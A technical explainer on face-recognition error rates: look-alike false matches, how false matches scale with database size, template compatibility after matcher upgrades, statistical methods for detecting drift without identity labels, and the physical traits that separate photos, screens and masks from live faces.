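The organisers of the 2025 rally published results in January 2026 on how much resemblance matters in selfie matching. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part, and that the median system's FMR was about 11 times higher for pairs of similar age, sex and race than for random pairs. Nobody wore a disguise or tried to look like anyone else, so this is what a system faces when someone borrows the identity card of a person who looks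 a bit like them.

Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a statement by one of the vendors, lists the requirements:

| Measure | Minimum requirement | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to process a selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Failure to process a document photo | 5% | 1% |
| FNMR | 5% | 1% |
| FMR | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum requirements and five met all the goals. Only three kept their FMR below 0.01% for similar pairs, and of those, only Paravision's also met the other goals.

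Another vendor, Shufti, published counts that show where the factor of 11 comes from. Its system made 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons, or 1 in 54,000. In about 250,000 comparisons between similar people, it made 50, or 1 in 5,000. That second rate, 0.02%, meets the rally's minimum requirement but misses its goal, although Shufti describes it as within both.

These counts also allow a rough estimate of how a different mix of users would change FMR. If the similar pairs are part of the 7.9 million, they make up about 3% of the comparisons and a third of the false matches. If their share rose to 20%, because the operator now served mostly one community or because fraudsters chose documents of people who look like them, FMR would nearly triple to about 1 in 20,000 without any change to the system.

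The estimate is less precise than millions of comparisons would suggest. The total is consistent with comparing every volunteer's selfie from each of three phones with everyone else's document, since 1,632 × 1,631 × 3 is just under 8 million. If that was the design, each pair of people was compared six times, and Shufti's 50 false matches could come from as few as nine pairs who look alike.

### A growing database

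In one-to-many search, false matches also increase with the number of templates. Suppose someone who isn't in the database walks past a camera. The chance that a given template does not falsely match them is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N templates matches is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

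P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

While N × FMR is much smaller than 1, P is close to N × FMR, so ten times as many templates produce about ten times as many searches with a false match. With an FMR of one in a million and 10,000 searches a day:

| Templates | Chance of a false match per search | Affected searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,300 |

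The first row is Grother's example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats among 10,000 visitors. Its security staff can manage five false alarms a day, but they would probably stop looking at the screen long before the number reached 950.

Operators usually respond by raising the threshold as the database grows. To keep P at 1% with a million templates, FMR has to fall from one in a million to about one in 100 million. For a hypothetical matcher whose non-mated scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.09, that means raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.51. If its mated scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, FNMR rises from about 0.03% to 0.7%. The higher threshold prevents the extra false alarms, but the system misses over 20 times as many of the people on the list. Real scores don't follow a bell curve that far from the mean, so operators have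 to set the threshold from test results.

Searches that always return the best few candidates for a human to review also become less accurate as the database grows, because every added template is another chance for a stranger to outscore the right person. The share of searches that rank the right person first tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the database size, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 templates lowers it by about as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

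The independence assumption is wrong in practice because all N comparisons in a search use the same image. A person with a common type of face, or a very blurred picture, may match several templates at once, while someone else matches none. Suppose half the people searched have an FMR of two in a million and the other half have practically zero. The average is still one in a million, but with a million templates, the first half get a false match in 86% of searches and the second half almost never do. Overall, 43% of searches have a false match, instead of the 63% the formula gives. So the formula can overstate how many searches go wrong, and it doesn't show that the errors fall repeatedly on the same people.

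NIST's tests partly support the formula. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) notes that scores on candidate lists tend to be higher in larger databases, which contain more people who resemble the person searched for. But Grother says that some algorithms' false positive rate stays roughly constant as the database grows. Those algorithms probably adjust each score based on the others, and NIST confirms that some don't carry out a search as N separate comparisons. The formula doesn't apply to such algorithms, and only a test with a database of the planned size will give their error rate.

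The number of false matches depends on who is in the database as well as how many people are in it. Grother gives an example with two groups that never falsely match each other. The first has 20,000 people in the database and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and the second has 80,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 10 million. If the system searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is enrolled, it makes about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. Adding 80,000 more people to the database raises the total from 208 to 216 if they all belong to the second group, or to 1,008 if they all belong to the first.

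Differences of this size occur in real algorithms. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women returned a false match. At that setting, one algorithm returned false matches for about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Grother names demographic effects and low resolution as the two technical components of false positives in live camera searches. He cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission said Rite Aid's system produced "thousands of false-positive matches" and banned the company from using face recognition for five years.

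Some apparent false matches in a large database are correct. In NIST's collection of 12 million police photos, very high non-mated scores came mainly from twins or siblings and from people enrolled under two identities. An operator who sees more of these scores as the database grows should look for duplicate records before raising the threshold.

### New software and old templates

Upgrading the matcher is the best defence against several of these problems. Grother lists the use of a legacy algorithm as a risk and recommends a regular "tech refresh", citing one developer whose algorithms' FNMR fell steadily between 2017 and 2026. But embeddings can be meaningfully compared only if they come from the same network. Two separately trained networks may each place images of one person close together, but in completely different parts of the embedding space.

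Suppose an old network places Anna at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1), and a new one swaps them. Each network separates the two perfectly. But if the system compares the new network's output for Anna's picture with the old templates, she scores 0 against herself and 1 against Ben. When templates have 512 numbers, an accidental match like this is very unlikely. The cosine similarity of two unrelated directions is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512 = 0.044, so a threshold of 0.35 would reject almost everyone.

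A partly finished upgrade is harder to notice than a failure on that scale, which is obvious within minutes. If 3% of the templates still come from the old network, the system rejects their owners every time, and the overall FNMR rises by up to three percentage points. Operators can easily mistake this rise for the effect of a bad camera or ageing. Storing the network's version number with every template prevents the mix-up by letting the software refuse to compare templates from different versions.

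The cleanest solution is to recompute all templates from the stored enrolment photos. The operator runs the photos through the new detector, alignment step and network, builds a second database alongside the old one, and sets a new threshold before switching over. At an assumed 100 photos a second, 10 million photos take about 28 hours. Computing time is rarely the main obstacle. Many operators delete the photos to protect privacy, and some templates exist only on a user's phone or smartcard.

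If the operator has no stored photos, it can run the old and new networks together for a while. The next time someone appears, the old network compares the new picture with their old template, and if the two match, the new network makes a new template from that picture. People who visit every day get a new template within a week, but those who come once a year may take a year or more. As with templates that update themselves, a single false match during this process gives a stranger a lasting template in the owner's name.

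Another approach is to train the new network so that it can still work with old templates. Shen, Xiong, Xia and Soatto (2020) introduced this as backward-compatible training in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. Developers commonly train a face network together with a classifier, which holds one direction wⱼ for each person j in the training set. For an image x of person y, with embedding φ(x), a standard loss is

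L(φ, w) = −log [ exp(w_y · φ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ(x)) ]

The loss is small when the embedding points towards the right person's direction and away from everyone else's. Shen and colleagues add a second term that uses the old network's classifier, w_old, which they keep fixed:

total loss = L(φ, w_new) + λ × L(φ, w_old)

The first term trains the new network in the normal way. The second penalises it for placing people where the old classifier wouldn't recognise them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example, the old directions for Anna and Ben are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the new network places a picture of Anna at (0.9, 0.1), the second term is 0.37. If it swaps the two people and places her at (0.1, 0.9), the term is 1.17, so training pushes the network back towards the old layout.

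Shen and colleagues count a new network as compatible if comparing its embeddings with old templates is more accurate than comparing old embeddings with old templates. This is a modest requirement. The old templates still contain the old network's errors, so the full benefit of the upgrade comes only after new templates replace them. Keeping the old embedding layout can also make the new network less accurate, and after several upgrades that layout may still come from a much weaker network trained years earlier.

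Later methods reduce this drawback by training the new network freely and then learning a conversion between the two sets of embeddings. A pure rotation preserves the angles between the new embeddings, so they match each other as well as before, but it may fit the old templates poorly. A less restricted conversion fits the old templates better but distorts the new embeddings. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) presents a compromise, a conversion that may depart from a rotation only to a limited extent. The paper is about image retrieval in general, where a few wrong results do little harm, so a passport gate operator would still have to test the method at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or lower.

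Whichever method the operator chooses, the old threshold is no longer valid. In Grother's comparison of two John Lennon photos, a score of 0.41 was a strong match for a 2025 algorithm from Paravision, while 0.56 was a failed match for a 2014 algorithm from NEC, and a 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the same pair 6,803.72. Two versions from the same vendor usually differ less, which makes an outdated threshold harder to notice. The threshold for the matcher tested on the Florida police photos fell from 0.53 to 0.49, so an operator who kept the old value would have rejected more people than necessary. If the threshold had risen instead, keeping the old value would have let in more strangers.

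To set a new threshold, the operator scores a large number of non-mated pairs with the new software and chooses the value at which the share of scores above it equals the desired false match rate (FMR). The pairs can come from the database, so no one needs to know who stood in front of the camera. Ten thousand templates, each from a different person, give about 50 million pairs, so for an FMR of one in a million the threshold goes just below the 50th highest score. The operator should first check those 50 pairs for people enrolled twice. If there are ten such pairs, the threshold is too high because ten of the 50 scores come from mated pairs.

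Enrolment photos are usually better than the pictures a gate takes, so this threshold may be wrong for live images. The operator should repeat the test with images from its own cameras, measuring FMR within each demographic group and FNMR on people whose identity it knows, such as staff. Relying on the vendor's figure is risky because setting thresholds to meet an FMR target was difficult in most cases in the department's 2024 test. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the Maryland test facility, advised the state's legislature that algorithms are updated frequently and that buyers should test them with images, databases and demographics like those in their own deployments. The same test is worth running after every update, ideally before all users depend on the new version and while the old one is still available.

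## Detecting drift when no one knows the true identities

An operator can't calculate reliable error rates without some knowledge of which comparisons were mated, meaning that both images showed the same person, and a working gate doesn't record that. When the gate rejects someone, she may be the passport's owner with the sun behind her, or a stranger using the owner's passport. When it accepts someone, the log shows a score above the threshold, which an honest user, a look-alike or a printed photo can produce. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) notes that tests of live systems typically yield only decision rates, the shares of people accepted and rejected.

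If a share π of attempts comes from impostors, and every image yields a usable template, then

rejection rate = (1 − π) × FNMR + π × (1 − FMR)

A rejection rate of about 3% is consistent with either a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 3% and no impostors, or an FNMR of 2% and 1% impostors. So a rise in the rejection rate from 2% to 3% could come from a dirty lens or a fraud ring, which call for very different responses from the operator.

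Some systems store scores only for accepted sessions, which hides part of the drift. The invented matcher from the ageing example has a mean mated score of 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a threshold of 0.50. If every mated score falls by 0.16, the mean drops to 0.54 and the system rejects 31% of honest users. But the average score in the log falls only to 0.58, because the log leaves out the rejected scores.

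### Counting false matches without labels

The false match rate (FMR) is easier to track, because the software can make non-mated comparisons without knowing who is at the gate. It compares each new image with the claimed template, and then with the templates of, say, 1,000 other people chosen at random. Nearly all of these extra comparisons are non-mated. An impostor's image produces a mated one only if he is enrolled himself and the software draws his template. The share of the extra scores above the threshold is an estimate of the current FMR. A site that takes 5,000 images a day gets 5 million extra comparisons, and at an FMR of one in a million it should see about five false matches a day.

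*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) recommended such cross-comparison to testers whose systems save images or features. A live system can do it without saving either, by making the comparisons at once, keeping the scores and deleting the embedding. ISO/IEC does not count scores as personally identifiable unless someone links them to identities or biometric data.

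FNMR can't be tracked this way because it requires pairs of images known to show the same person. The only candidate pair is the new image and the claimed template, and no one knows whether those show the same person.

Duplicate records distort the FMR estimate, just as they distort a new threshold. If 1% of the people in a database of 100,000 have a second record, about one in 10 million random comparisons will compare a person with their own second record. That inflates a true FMR of one in a million by 10% and doubles an FMR of one in 10 million. Staff should remove the duplicates but keep twins in the count, since a match between twins is a real false match. However, a single pair of twins who use the gate every day can dominate the estimate.

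Random pairs of people are also easier to tell apart than pairs of similar age, sex and race, as the 2025 rally showed, but similar pairs matter more in fraud. An operator who holds data on age, sex and race can keep a second count restricted to similar pairs, though neither count includes spoofs.

### How much data a low rate needs

*Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) notes that many logins and e-gates have to keep the false match rate near 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or lower. The lower the rate, the longer an operator has to wait for enough false matches to measure it.

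Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. NIST (2015) lists publications on the rule, including a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?"

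With 300 trials and no errors, the bound is 1%. The same rule gives the 30,000 comparisons mentioned earlier for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. A good system can easily fail that test, because a system with a true FMR of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of producing no false matches in 30,000 trials.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate, but an operator needs an estimate of the rate to notice a change. ISO/IEC also gives the rule of 30, under which a tester who has seen at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) calculated in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* that the number of trials needed to get within 10% with 95% confidence is about 370 divided by the error rate.

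| FMR | No errors, to show it is no higher | 30 errors, to get within 30% | Trials to get within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 million | 370 million |

The site with 5 million comparisons a day would therefore need six days to accumulate 30 false matches. If its FMR doubled, it would average ten false matches a day instead of five, but even at the original rate, about 3% of days would have ten or more by chance. Over a week, the increase from 35 to 70 would be easy to detect.

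All these numbers assume independent trials, and Mansfield and Wayman call both rules over-optimistic for that reason. A tester learns less from ten pairs of images from each of 100 people than from one pair from each of 1,000, because some people are consistently easier to confuse than others. Strict independence would require two new people for every non-mated comparison, or 6 million people to show an FMR of one in a million. ISO/IEC accepts cross-comparison instead, since the extra comparisons reduce the uncertainty even though they overlap.

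The standard also has a formula for the remaining uncertainty when a tester compares everyone with everyone. Rewritten for the number of false matches F among n people, it is

variance of F ≈ Σ (cᵢ + dᵢ)² − 4F² / n

where cᵢ counts the false matches against person i's template and dᵢ counts those made by person i's images. Suppose 1,000 people produce 100 false matches. If nobody is involved in more than one, the variance is 200 − 40 = 160, and the standard deviation is about 13% of F. If the same ten templates attract ten false matches each, from 100 different people, the variance is 1,060 and the standard deviation is 33% of F. An operator in the second case who assumed independence would put it at 10% and raise alarms over ordinary fluctuations.

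Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, demonstrated this mistake by simulating two algorithms with the same true FMR of 10%, tested on 50 people with five images each. Three common ways of calculating confidence intervals, including one that ignores the overlap between pairs, could lead a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse. They recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method that works for rates near zero, with the variance adjusted for people who appear in many pairs.

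### Weak labels for false rejections

To estimate FNMR, operators have to infer people's identities from what happens after a rejection. If the gate rejects someone and then accepts a person with the same passport 20 seconds later, the first attempt was probably a false rejection. If it keeps rejecting them, an officer checks the document at a desk. On a phone, the user's passcode serves as the follow-up check.

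These labels cover different people, so using only one of them can mislead. In this invented example, a low camera replaces a good one between two months:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 300 | 500 |
| Accepted on a quick retry | 220 | 200 |
| Confirmed as genuine at the desk | 75 | 290 |
| FNMR estimated from retries alone | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| FNMR estimated from both | 2.95% | 4.9% |

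The new camera made some people fail every time. They never produced a successful retry, so an operator who counted only successful retries would think the new camera was slightly better than the old one. Counting first attempts rather than all attempts also matters, because people who are rejected try again, and a few unlucky users would otherwise supply a large share of the data.

The labels are sometimes wrong. An impostor may fail and then hand the phone to its owner, which looks like a successful retry. Officers also make mistakes, since people are poor at matching strangers' faces. If nobody checks the people the gate accepted, a fraud goes unnoticed until the victim complains, perhaps weeks later.

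### Comparing old scores with new ones

Since labels are scarce, most monitoring compares unlabelled data. The operator keeps a reference set from a period when the system worked well and uses a statistical test to check whether recent data differ from it. The simplest data to compare are the scores for how well each face matches the template of the claimed identity.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts scores into bins. If pᵢ is the share of old scores in bin i and qᵢ the share of new ones,

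PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Each term is zero when a bin's share stays the same and positive when it moves either way. Suppose the shares in three bins, from low scores to high, change from 5%, 15% and 80% to 10%, 20% and 70%:

| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 0.05 × ln(2.00) = 0.035 |
| Middle | 15% | 20% | 0.05 × ln(1.33) = 0.014 |
| High | 80% | 70% | −0.10 × ln(0.875) = 0.013 |

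The index is 0.062, well under the usual alarm level of 0.1. But if the lowest bin falls below the match threshold, rejections have doubled.

The problem here is the fixed alarm level, which doesn't depend on how much data there is or where the threshold lies. Chance alone produces an index of about (k − 1)/n when k bins hold n new scores and the reference set is much larger. With three bins and 10,000 scores, that is 0.0002, so an index of 0.062 clearly reflects a real change. With ten bins and 100 scores from a quiet side entrance, chance alone gives about 0.09, so the alarm would often go off when nothing had changed.

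The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every score s, it takes the share of old scores at or below s and the share of new ones, and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

In the example, the cumulative shares are 5% and 20% for the old scores and 10% and 30% for the new ones, so D is at least 0.10. With n scores on each side, the result is significant at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.136 for 200 scores and 0.061 for 1,000, so 1,000 would be enough to detect this change and 200 would not. With 100,000 scores, the threshold falls to 0.006, and the test will flag differences that are too small to matter.

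The KS test is weak at the low end of the mated scores, where a face-recognition operator most needs it. Suppose the rejection rate triples from 0.6% to 1.8% while the rest of the scores stay the same. The KS statistic, D, is then only 0.012, and the test needs about 26,000 scores in each sample for a gap that size to be significant. Comparing the two rejection rates takes about 630 per sample. Operators should therefore chart the rejection rate before adding more elaborate statistics.

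### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings may reveal changes that don't show up in a single score, but they are hard to put into bins. Splitting each number in a 512-number embedding into two ranges would produce 2^512 bins, almost all empty. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, instead group the old embeddings into clusters and track the share of new embeddings nearest to each cluster's centre. In their tests, using more than six to ten clusters added little sensitivity. They tested text rather than faces, and most of them work for a company that sells monitoring software.

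Another option is to run a KS test on each of the 512 numbers separately. At the usual 5% level, about 26 of these tests would give a false alarm even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 5% by 512 and reporting drift only if at least one test reaches the resulting level of about 0.01%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart:

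k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

MMD² = average k among old pairs + average k among new pairs − 2 × average k between old and new

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and testers often set it to the median distance between embeddings. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old images, 0.58 among new ones and 0.55 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.08. To test whether this could be chance, the software shuffles the old and new images together, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffled values reach 0.08, the p-value is about 0.003. The computation grows with the square of the number of images, and 10,000 on each side make about 200 million pairs.

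Another way to detect drift is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The operator trains it on half of the images and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy will be around 50%, the same as guessing. With 1,000 test images, half from each period, the standard deviation of accuracy from guessing is 1.6 percentage points, so 56% is strong evidence of a change. The classifier also ranks the images by how confidently it assigns them to the new period. Staff can look at the top-ranked images and may quickly see what they have in common, such as a smear from a dirty lens.

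Both methods can mistake a change in who is travelling for drift, because a face embedding mainly describes who someone is. A school holiday that changes who travels will therefore change the embeddings even if the gate works perfectly. Commuters who pass every day also make the images dependent, so the shuffling should move all of a person's images together. Testing the difference between each new embedding and the claimed template would remove much of the identity information. In principle this leaves mostly the effects of capture and ageing, though it doesn't seem to have been tried on a live system.

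### Catching gradual change

A daily test can miss a small change that lasts. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable. If xₜ is the rejection rate on day t and μ is the normal rate,

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − a)

Subtracting the allowance a each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. Suppose the normal rate is 2.0% with a daily standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is what chance produces with about 2,200 sessions a day. The operator sets a to 0.15 points and h to 1.5. If the rate rises to 2.3% and stays there, C grows by an average of 0.15 a day and reaches the limit after about ten days. An alarm for any single day above 2.9% takes 44 days on average to detect the same rise. CUSUM also gives slightly fewer false alarms here, about one every two and a half years instead of one every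 two years.

The reference has to stay fixed. If the operator always compares this week with last week, a lens that gets a little dirtier every week never causes an alarm.

### Which tests find harmful drift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran the best-known comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They altered some of the images in sets of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, using noise, rotation, zoom and other changes, and counted how often each test detected the alterations at the 5% significance level.

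| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the outputs of the deployed classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier separating old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method applied simple KS tests to the deployed model's existing outputs. For face recognition, the closest equivalent is probably the comparison score, which is encouraging because every system calculates it. The separating classifier needed more data than the other methods because it had to train on half of the images before it could test for drift.

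Changes that affected only some images were much harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of the changes when they affected every image and 54% when they affected one in ten. Using 10,000 images raised the second figure only to 66%. If an airport replaces the camera at one gate out of ten, testing 1,000 images from that gate will therefore probably work better than testing 10,000 from all the gates.

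Many of the changes these tests find are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test sets for the digits. For the sixes, the p-value was below one in a billion because writers had slanted them differently, but this didn't affect accuracy. In another experiment, they showed a classifier objects from angles it had not been trained on. The tests detected the change, but the classifier worked as well as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues more generally that tests on single variables are independent of a model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive.

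To separate harmful from harmless changes, Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining true labels for the images that the separating classifier most confidently classifies as new. If the deployed model performs poorly on those images, the change is probably harmful. They needed labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. An operator could have staff establish the identity behind 50 such sessions, but because these are the most unusual sessions, their error rate will overstate the overall rate.

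More recent methods try to measure the loss of accuracy directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes watching for disagreement between models rather than for changes in the data. If models that fit the old data equally well start to disagree on new data, at least one of them is wrong. The method provably detects deterioration from a limited number of samples, under certain assumptions about how the data change. A face-recognition operator could apply the idea by running a second matcher on the same sessions. Whenever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 2% of sessions, their error rates add up to at least 2%. This check misses cases where both matchers make the same error, which can happen when someone wears a surgical mask.

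*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. Suppose a second matcher labels 10,000 sessions, and by its labels the gate got 1.5% wrong. Staff find the true answer for 500 randomly chosen sessions, which gives an error rate of 2.6%, while the second matcher's labels give 1.6% for the same sessions. The operator adds the one-point difference to the original 1.5% and estimates an error rate of 2.5%. The method also keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit across repeated checks, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level, run every day, would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

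An operator can't tell from an alarm what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates, without current labels, how much performance would recover if engineers fixed one particular problem. For a gate, they could estimate whether new lamps or new enrolment photos would prevent more rejections.

It is unclear how well these methods work for live face recognition. The digit and small-photograph datasets used to test them have about ten classes and fairly high error rates, while a gate has thousands of users and rejects one in a hundred. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a working gate or banking app, probably because their operators rarely share logs.

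### Estimating error rates from unlabelled scores

Good matchers give mated and non-mated pairs very different scores, so a histogram of unlabelled scores usually has two humps. In 2022, Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, used this to estimate both error rates without any identity labels. They treat the scores as a mixture of two distributions:

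p(s) = (1 − π) × p₀(s) + π × p₁(s)

Here p₀ describes non-mated scores, p₁ describes mated scores and π is the share of mated pairs. Software fits p₀, p₁ and π to the histogram. FMR is the fraction of p₀ above the threshold, and FNMR is the fraction of p₁ below it.

The errors lie in the tails of the humps, where there are few scores, so the error estimates depend heavily on the assumed shapes. Ordinary bell curves fitted poorly, so Chouldechova and colleagues used curves that can be wider on one side and have heavier tails. They also needed a good initial estimate of π, because non-mated pairs vastly outnumber mated ones in a collection of face photos.

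On one public collection, Racial Faces in the Wild, the estimates were close to the true rates, and the method correctly showed that a network trained without African faces did worse on them. On a second collection, MORPH, it overestimated FNMR and underestimated FMR, and the true values fell outside its uncertainty bands. The curves fitted MORPH well when the researchers supplied all the labels, so the difficulty was in deciding whether borderline pairs showed the same person. The bias was consistent across groups, so the method still identified the groups with higher error rates. That suggests it is better at detecting a change in FNMR than at measuring its level, provided the bias stays the same as conditions change.

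For a gate, random cross-comparison supplies p₀, so only π and p₁ need to be estimated. Suppose non-mated scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and the matcher's mated scores have a mean of 0.70, with a threshold of 0.50. If 1% of 10,000 sessions come from impostors, the gate rejects about 160 people. Roughly 100 of them score near 0 and the other 60 just under 0.50. Fitting the mixture easily separates the two groups and gives an FNMR of about 0.6%.

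Real rejections don't separate as cleanly. A genuine user with a scarf over her face may score 0.05, and the mixture model will classify her as an impostor. An impostor who resembles the passport's owner may score 0.45 and be classified as genuine, and a good spoof will score in the same range as genuine users. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their tests on collections of photographs, which contain no spoofs and no people who deliberately borrow a look-alike's passport.

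Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, start from rough identity labels. They search the web for a person's name and download the recent photos, many of which show someone else. Five commercial cloud services then score how similar each pair of photos under that name is. Photos of the right person match each other and form a block of high scores, which the method finds using the leading eigenvector of the score matrix. The five services vote on each photo, and the method discards names with no block or more than one.

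The resulting labels agreed with human ones for 99.5% of celebrity photos and 97.8% of photos of Olympic athletes, which were smaller and often taken during competition. Labelling by hand took 200 hours. The estimated error rates were slightly too low, partly because the method discards difficult cases. It also relies on the services it is testing, so if all five reject the same photo of the right person, that error is not counted.

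Knott and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for very low-resolution images, identical twins, surgical masks and extreme age differences. These include several of the main causes of drift. The method is more useful for detecting changes in software. A company that rents face recognition from a cloud provider may not hear about an update, but it can repeat the test every few months to check whether the service has changed.

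### Image quality as an early signal

Quality scores can be calculated for every image, including those that never reach the matcher, without knowing who is in the picture. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* suggests using them as a survey statistic. Over a large collection, they can reveal trends, differences between sites, and daily or seasonal patterns. If quality falls at gate 7 but not at neighbouring gates, the likely cause is the camera at gate 7. Low sunlight is more likely if quality falls at every gate on winter afternoons.

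Some algorithms report separate measures for properties such as focus, lighting and head pose, which helps to identify the cause of drift. An increase in upward-tilted faces points to a camera that has slipped, and a loss of focus points to a dirty lens. The operator should chart the worst few per cent of scores as well as the average, because most rejections come from these low scores.

Image quality scores predict false rejections only roughly. NIST compared airport webcam pictures with good application photos and set the threshold so that 15 accurate matchers had an FNMR of 1%. It then removed the 1% of pictures that a quality algorithm rated worst. A perfect algorithm would have removed every picture that caused a false rejection and brought FNMR to zero, but real ones gave some of those pictures good scores. They were better at finding the very worst pictures than at finding the worst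 5%. A drop in quality is therefore a reason to inspect the camera, but operators can't use it to calculate how many extra rejections will occur.

Some kinds of drift don't affect image quality scores. A sharp, well-lit picture of someone who enrolled 15 years ago gets a high score and may still fail to match. A faulty matcher update or a growing database also leaves the scores unchanged. An update to the quality algorithm can make the scores jump even though the pictures are the same, so the operator should rescore some old pictures after every update.

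## Photos, screens and masks used to fool face recognition

A sharp printed photo of the account holder can get high quality and comparison scores, so those scores can't be relied on to detect the attack. Presentation attack detection (PAD) relies on physical differences between a live face and the attack instrument, which is the object or disguise that the attacker presents. These differences range from obvious to very slight, depending on the instrument.

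### What each instrument leaves behind

A camera magnifies near things more than distant ones, so the proportions of a real face appear to change as the camera moves closer. If a phone is 40 cm from the tip of someone's nose and the ears are 10 cm further back, the nose appears 50/40 = 1.25 times as large, relative to the ears, as it really is. At 25 cm the ratio is 35/25 = 1.4. A photo of the same face is flat, so the nose and ears are nearly the same distance from the camera and their proportions stay fixed as the phone moves closer.

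Screens are flat, like printed photos, but their pixels can also overlap with the camera's pixel grid to produce faint bands called a moiré pattern. For example, if 105 screen pixels fall on every 100 camera pixels, the two grids go in and out of step five times over that distance, and a band appears about every 20 camera pixels. Some combinations of screen and camera don't produce a visible pattern.

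Each heartbeat also slightly changes the colour of a live person's skin, and software can measure this from video. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, say that prints and video replays lack these changes. That is true of prints, but a video of a live person may preserve some of the colour change.

Some of the light that hits skin enters it, scatters beneath the surface and comes out again. Paper, cloth and silicone scatter light differently, so a mask that matches the colour of skin to the eye may still look very different from skin in infrared light.

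| Attack instrument | What the camera sees | What differs from a live face |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | A flat, still face | No depth, expression or pulse; paper reflects light differently |
| Screen replay | A flat face that can blink and talk | No depth; pixel pattern, glare and the screen's own light |
| Paper or fabric mask | A printed face curved around a head | Blurred or stretched skin texture; little expression |
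| Rigid mask | A three-dimensional face that doesn't move | Still cheeks and mouth; no pulse; wrong reflectance |
| Silicone mask | A three-dimensional face that moves a little | Weak pulse signal; wrong reflectance; edges near the eyes and mouth |
| Make-up | A live face with altered colours and shading | Pigment on the skin; shading that may not fit the real shape |
| Covering used for evasion | A face with parts hidden or patterned | The covering itself |

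Some attack instruments don't fit the table. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) examines faces printed on T-shirts, which border authorities had already identified as a possible threat. The obvious clue is that the face is in the wrong place on the body, but a detector that processes only the cropped face will miss it. *Ghost Attack* (2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first dataset of attacks that use an optical projection of a face instead of a print, screen or mask.

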